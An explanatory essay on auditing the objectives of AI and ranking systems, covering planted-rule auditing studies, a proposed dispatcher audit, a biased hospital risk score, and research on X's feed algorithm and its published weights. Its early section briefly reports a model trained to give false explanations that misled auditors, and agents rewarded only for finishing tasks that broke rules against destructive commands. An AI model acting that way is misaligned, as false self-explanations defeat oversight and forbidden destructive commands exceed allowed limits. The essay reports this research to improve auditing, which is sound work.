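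### Testing auditors on planted omissions

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted rules in 720 models that ignore most of the information they are given. Each model reads ten facts, for instance about a car it might buy, and answers yes or no based on only one to four of them. The auditor, again a language model, sees ten random cases with the model's answers and tries to work out the rule. One of the auditor's scores, F1, combines precision (the share of the facts it names that are in the rule) and recall (the share of the facts in the rule that it names).

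When the models had no training in explaining themselves, the auditor averaged 62% from the answers alone and 78% with a tool that traces inside the model how much each fact contributed to the answer. For rules that used four facts, the scores fell to 34% and 57%. When the team had trained a model to give a false explanation, an auditor that read the explanation did worse than one that ignored it.

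The Pando auditors had to work out which facts mattered, though most of the facts are not costs. They also couldn't choose their cases. If they could, changing one fact at a time would have taken 11 cases, a starting case and one for each of the 10 changes. Even then, they could have missed a fact that matters only in combination with others.

A planted-omission test would instead use costs with known weights, some of them exactly zero. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) shows that researchers can plant weights through examples. The team trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose for 100 invented characters, each of whom compared options such as flats or refrigerators on five attributes. Each character gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100, and the models saw only the resulting choices. Weights estimated from the models' new choices correlated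 with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. Only about 25 of the 500 weights would fall within 5 points of zero by chance, so high overall correlations don't show whether the method can recognise a zero.

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained agents with and without a penalty for harm, using a small model that runs commands on a computer. Agents rewarded only for finishing the task broke the rules against destructive commands 3.71 times per attempt, compared with 0.66 for agents that were also penalised. Both kinds finished only about one task in ten. The difference in reward is known and its effect is easy to see, but Li and Shi did not ask anyone to infer the reward from the behaviour.

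No published study appears to have combined these parts. A team could train several dozen copies of a language-model dispatcher on example choices, varying the weights on disturbance, drivers' exhaustion and delays to other traffic between copies. Some copies would give a cost no weight, some a small weight and some a large one. Others would follow a fixed limit, or give disturbance a weight but receive a map that doesn't show it. The examples would never describe the costs as important or unimportant, so auditors couldn't discover a copy's objective by getting it to repeat its training examples.

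Before the auditors start, the team would have to check that each copy behaves as intended, as Kane and colleagues did, because a weight of zero in the rule that generated the examples doesn't guarantee a weight of zero in the trained copy. The check also has to include large enough costs. With the original two plans, copies with weights of 0 and 0.1 would both use the street as long as each van caused no more than 5 units of disturbance.

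The auditors would receive ordinary route logs and a limited number of simulated mornings they could design. For each cost, they would report a range for its weight and a verdict of omitted, weighed or undecided. Some auditors would also get access to the copies' internals or training data, to show how much this access adds to what behaviour alone reveals. The scoring would have to count every small weight that an auditor mistook for zero, because an auditor could identify all the omitted costs by calling every cost omitted.

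## What audits of deployed feeds and scoring systems have shown

Companies sometimes disclose enough about a product for outsiders to check what an audit implied. Two examples are a score that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care and the feed of the social network X, formerly Twitter. Three research teams studied the feed in 2023 and 2024, and X published its current ranking weights in August 2026.

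### Patients with the same score

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial score that hospitals used to find patients who most needed extra help, such as a dedicated team of nurses. At the hospital they studied, patients with scores in the top 3% automatically became candidates for this help. The software calculated the score from insurance records and did not use race.

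The researchers compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white. At the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. If the score measured need, patients with the same score should have been about equally ill, whatever their race. Black and white patients with the same score did, however, have about the same medical spending. We would expect this pattern from a score that predicts spending, and the developer had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs.

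Spending is a poor proxy for illness in people who get less care when they are ill. With the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than white patients. Suppose each condition leads to $2,000 of spending for patients who can easily see a doctor and $1,600 for patients who can't. A predicted cost of $8,000 then means four conditions in the first group and five in the second, but both patients get the same score. Illness is only partly omitted here, because it raises the score when it leads to spending but has no weight when it goes untreated.

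The gap could also have arisen because insurance records contain less about patients who seldom see a doctor, in which case even a score designed to predict illness might have underestimated how ill they were. The team tested this by training new predictors on the same kind of records with different targets. When the target was total cost, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of scores. When the target was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year, they made up 26.7%. The records therefore held enough information to place many more Black patients in the top 3%, and the choice of target had kept them out.

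The developer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it then tried a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This was a test on existing records, so it doesn't show how patients fared afterwards.

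Obermeyer and colleagues had the score itself, the records behind it and separate measurements of health. Auditors of X's feed could see only which posts it selected, and they couldn't set up a test situation, as a tester can for a coding agent by putting a trap in a folder. They needed something to compare the selection with, and X provides a second feed that simply lists the latest posts from the accounts a person follows.

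### Anger, hostility and what users say they want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the algorithmic and chronological feeds of 806 US users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten posts from each of a user's two feeds, then asked the user about all the posts, mixed in random order. They had preregistered their hypotheses and analysis.

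The comparison controls for the accounts people choose to follow. If someone follows many angry people, both feeds will contain angry posts, and only the difference between the feeds counts. The table gives the main differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much posts in the chronological feed vary.

| Outcome | Algorithmic feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
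| Anger expressed by the author, political posts only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see posts like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see posts like this, political posts only | −0.18 |

The last two rows are about whether the feed was angrier because people wanted angry posts. Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's posts, but they wanted its political posts less than the political posts in the chronological feed. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed. So for political posts, what kept people on Twitter differed from what they said they wanted.

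The algorithm's posts made readers feel more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions the survey covered. The team had predicted that readers would feel happier but less angry, because platforms test their algorithms partly on whether users return.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's US users, and people scrolling normally would have skipped many of the posts they had to judge in the survey. Readers might also misjudge an author's emotions, so the team had GPT-4 label the posts as well and got similar results. The study covers one moment, so it doesn't show whether the change in people's opinions of the other side lasted.

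Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked posts by stated preferences. It kept the ten posts each person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty they had judged. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's selection. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing posts by the other political side, and the fall in hostility came mainly from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by stated preferences could therefore create an echo chamber.

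This alternative objective counts what each reader wants, but a reader may want posts that insult other people, and it leaves out what those people want. When the team broke ties in favour of posts without such hostility, the selection contained far less of it and no more posts from readers' own side. In all these simulations, the algorithm had already chosen about half of the available posts for engagement, so there may have been few civil posts from the other side to select.

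### Switching the algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether a feed changes people's views over time, which a difference between two sets of posts doesn't show. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active US users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the team could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

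Switching on X's feed algorithm increased people's engagement with the platform by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching it on had no detectable effect on which party they supported or on how much they disliked the other one. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions.

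The team attributes the difference to the algorithm's effect on which accounts people follow. People who switched it on followed more conservative activists, and people who switched it off kept following the same accounts. The team also looked at what participants would have seen in the chronological feed at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for those who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had never left the chronological feed.

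An auditor who only switches an algorithm off could wrongly conclude that it had no influence, and anyone who tests a system for long-term effects could make the same mistake. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram switched off their algorithms and found no political effects. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of algorithmic and chronological feeds has a related limitation. If the algorithm has already influenced whom people follow, the chronological feed contains part of its effect, and the difference between the two feeds misses that part.

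The asymmetry might instead arise because the people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may differ from the others in ways the team didn't measure, such as how much control they want over what they read. The estimate for switching on comes from only about 1,200 people, and the team relied on most participants' own reports of whether they had stuck to their assigned feed. The shift in opinions seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

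Gauthier and colleagues also recorded what each feed contained. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up 33% and 32%. Posts from news organisations made up 11.3% of the algorithmic feed and 26.7% of the chronological one. The average post had 13,212 likes in the algorithmic feed and 2,781 in the chronological one.

None of these figures shows that X's objective contained a term for politics. X could have boosted conservative posts directly, but a feed that ranked posts only by expected engagement would also have promoted them if they attracted more engagement. An earlier study that the team cites found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content years before Elon Musk bought the company, so a change ordered by Musk is less likely to be the whole explanation. The shift in opinions is even weaker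 evidence about the objective, because a feed can change what people believe without giving any weight to those beliefs.

### The role of replies

If the feed promotes posts that people say they don't want, it may be learning from their behaviour. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined whether different kinds of engagement could explain this. In September and October 2024, they asked 715 US users how important 19 values, such as tradition, caring and personal security, were to them. A language model then labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts these users followed, and the team estimated which values made the algorithm more likely to promote a post.

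The researchers ranked the values by their importance to each person and by how much the algorithm promoted them, then measured the match by rank correlation, which is negative when the two rankings tend to be opposed. The posts available from followed accounts had a correlation of 0.30 with people's values, so people mostly followed accounts that shared their values. For the posts the algorithm promoted, the correlation was −0.15. The table shows the results by party, along with the team's figures for what people did with posts.

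| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but which posts they replied to had almost no relationship with those values. The team suggests that people, especially Democrats, reply in order to object. The algorithm then treats the reply as a sign of interest and shows them more similar posts. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but in the ranking code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply had 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

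The difference between the parties is better established than this explanation for it. The team's preregistered replication found a correlation of −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. But the engagement data came from only 961 actions by 149 people, and about 65 of those actions (6.8%) were replies. The algorithm also generally promoted tradition, obedience to rules and societal security, and demoted caring and concern for nature. If it did so equally for everyone, people who care more about nature than tradition would get feeds that match their values less well, even if the algorithm had learned nothing from their replies.

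Epstein and colleagues accept that the mechanism still needs an experimental test. In an article for the public on Stuff, members of the team were less cautious and called the weight on replies "the smoking gun". Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* reports that users engage more with content they disagree with, but the figures for likes and reposts contradict this claim.

Better evidence for the mechanism came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier confirmed that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait" (posts designed to make people angry). According to Bier, X knew that angry replies were causing people to see more ragebait. X had therefore increased the weight on replies to friends' posts the month before. Bier credited the change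 with cutting ragebait by an order of magnitude, but gave no measurements to support that figure.

### The weights X published

Twitter first released parts of its ranking code in 2023. Its engineers said they had left out anything that could compromise users' safety and privacy or weaken the platform's defences against bad actors. They withheld the training data and the trained models for similar reasons. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, objected that the part of the code that ranks posts from strangers was incomplete without the models, data and parameters. The release did include a list of weights, but Twitter changed them soon afterwards. *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, warned that such a list remains useful only if the company keeps it up to date,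 and that people can use it to game the ranking.

X released a new version in January 2026. Its documentation, xAI's *X algorithm*, describes a model that predicts how likely a person is to engage with each post in various ways, and a final score that is a weighted combination of the predictions. Musk presented the release as a victory for transparency, but in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers said the code was of little use to anyone trying to understand how X now works.

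The August 2026 release addressed part of this criticism. It made the published code 10 to 15 times larger and added the parameters that weight the signals, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The table compares some of these parameters with the 2023 weights, as listed by PostEverywhere, a company that sells social media software.

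| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | not listed | 20 |
| Follow the author | not listed | 4 |
| Mark as "not interested" | −74, with muting and blocking | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −74, as above | −58.8 |
| Block the author | −74, as above | −31.2 |
| Report the post | −369 | −234 |

Each weight multiplies a predicted probability. For one viewer and one post, the main part of the score is

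score = 0.5·P(like) + 5·P(reply) − 234·P(report) + …

and the full sum has about sixty terms, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of the repository that its author carried out with the help of AI. Some people divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The formula doesn't count the likes or reports that a post has already received. It uses the chance that this particular viewer will like or report it. If that chance of a report rises by 0.01 percentage points, the score falls by as much as it would if the chance of a like fell by 4.68 points.

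The size of a weight is also a poor guide to how much X cares about an action. According to comments in the code, the weights partly compensate for how often people take each action. Reports are so rare that a small weight on them would hardly affect any post's position.

Imagine two posts, one calm and one designed to annoy. Both come from accounts that the viewer follows but that don't follow the viewer back. The model makes these predictions:

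| Post | Like | Reply | Report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.077 |
| Annoying | 4% | 3% | 0.02% | 0.123 |

The annoying post ranks higher, although the viewer is less likely to like it and twice as likely to report it. Its extra two percentage points of reply probability add 0.1 to its score, more than it loses on likes and reports. The order would reverse only if the chance of a report rose to about 0.04%.

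### Which costs have a term

The published formula uses predictions of what one viewer will do with one post, such as reply to it, report it or look at it for a certain number of seconds. Costs therefore enter the ranking in different ways, and some don't enter at all.

| Cost | How the published code takes it into account |
|---|---|
| The viewer dislikes the post enough to hide, mute, block or report | Negative terms in the score |
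| One author fills the feed | A separate rule that reduces the score of each further post by that author, down to 25% |
| Spam and forbidden content | Filters outside the score |
| The viewer becomes angry or thinks worse of the other side | Only through the viewer's predicted actions |
| The viewer would rather have seen something else | Only through the viewer's predicted actions |
| The viewer's views shift over several weeks | No listed term |
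| People who never see the post suffer because of it | No listed term |

An infuriating post scores lower if the viewer is likely to report it and higher if the viewer is likely to argue with it. The code predicts these actions but has no separate term for the anger itself. Similarly, the hospital score counted illness only to the extent that it led to spending.

The score can even count the cost that Gauthier and colleagues studied as a benefit. In their experiment, the algorithm's influence persisted because people followed new accounts. The 2026 code gives a predicted follow a weight of 4, so a post scores higher when it is likely to win its author a follower. None of the listed terms covers what the viewer will read or come to believe as a result.

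The clearest gap is harm to people outside the platform. After a fatal attack in the UK in 2024, false claims spread on X that the attacker was a Muslim immigrant or asylum seeker. Mobs then attacked mosques and refugee shelters, as Amnesty International (2025) describes in its assessment of X's published code. Someone who believes and enjoys such a post is unlikely to report it, so the predicted chance of a report barely lowers the post's score, however much danger the post creates for others. The viewer's reactions can reflect this externality only when the viewer objects on other people's behalf.

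A cost without a term in the score may still affect what people see, because X also filters posts after ranking them. The filters work like the dispatcher's limit on vans, since they can remove a post whatever its score. Posts from accounts the viewer follows skip 26 of the checks that apply to strangers' posts, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, so a post can disappear for one person and remain visible to another. An auditor might mistake this for a difference in weights.

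### What the audits could have inferred

From the posts alone, Milli and colleagues could reasonably conclude that the feed did not penalize hostility enough to offset whatever made hostile posts attractive. They could not have shown that the feed had no penalty for hostility, because enough predicted replies would outweigh a small one. Predicted reports can also have the same effect as such a penalty, because they lower the scores of hostile posts for viewers likely to report them.

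None of the three audits could have recovered the weights, because the researchers never saw X's predictions. A feed that gives replies a weight of 10 and predicts a 1% chance of a reply behaves the same way as one that gives them a weight of 5 and predicts a 2% chance. If angry posts rank too high, an outsider can't tell whether the weight on replies is large or the model overestimates how many replies angry posts will get.

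The published numbers allow a rough check on the explanation proposed by Epstein and colleagues, which requires replies to count for more overall than likes. In the 2023 weights, a reply has 27 times the weight of a like, but likes are far more common. The check assumes that the model's predictions match the frequencies in their sample, where 6.8% of engagements are replies and at most 93.2% are likes. With the 2023 weights, replies then add an average of 0.92 to the score per engagement and likes add at most 0.47, which fits the explanation. With the 2026 weights, replies add 0.34, so likes may count for more. These are averages, though, and a post's rank depends on how far its own predictions differ from those of other posts.

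The code X released in August 2026 can't be used to confirm what was in the feeds that the three teams audited, and their results may not describe the present feed. Milli and colleagues collected their data before Twitter had published any code, Gauthier and colleagues finished three years before the 2026 release, and the autumn 2024 data fall between the two published versions. By 2026, X had replaced both the prediction model and the weights, and it can change either at any time. Outsiders also can't verify that X's servers run exactly the code it publishes.

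The change to friends' posts shows how a difference between versions could mislead. The code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, which quadruples it, although Bier described the change as a "15x boost". It applies to original posts when the author and the viewer follow each other. If the calm post in the example came from such a friend, its score would rise from 0.077 to 0.227, above the annoying post's 0.123. The annoying post would move down the feed even though its score had not changed.

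X had raised the scores of posts from mutual follows, which compete with ragebait. An auditor who compared the feed before and after the change would find less ragebait and might wrongly infer that X had begun to penalise anger. The auditor could distinguish the two explanations by checking the feeds of people who have no mutual follows, where a penalty for anger would reduce ragebait but the boost would not.

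Nobody could have worked out from the list of weights in the code that political posts in the algorithmic feed would be 0.75 standard deviations angrier. The list doesn't mention anger, and the difference depends on which posts people write and how others react to them, so it took an audit of real feeds to find it. An auditor still needs the weights to explain how the formula produces this effect, because they determine which predicted actions it rewards.

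The August 2026 release makes a closer test possible. Slashdot reports that Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that people can run some of the systems, including the ranker, outside the company. With volunteers' permission to use their histories, an auditor could compare posts the way Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients. The auditor would pick posts that the ranker scores equally for a volunteer, then ask that volunteer how much they want to see each one. If volunteers consistently want the hostile posts less than other posts with the same score, the score leaves out something they care about. To find harm to others, the auditor would also have to ask the people whom the posts attack.
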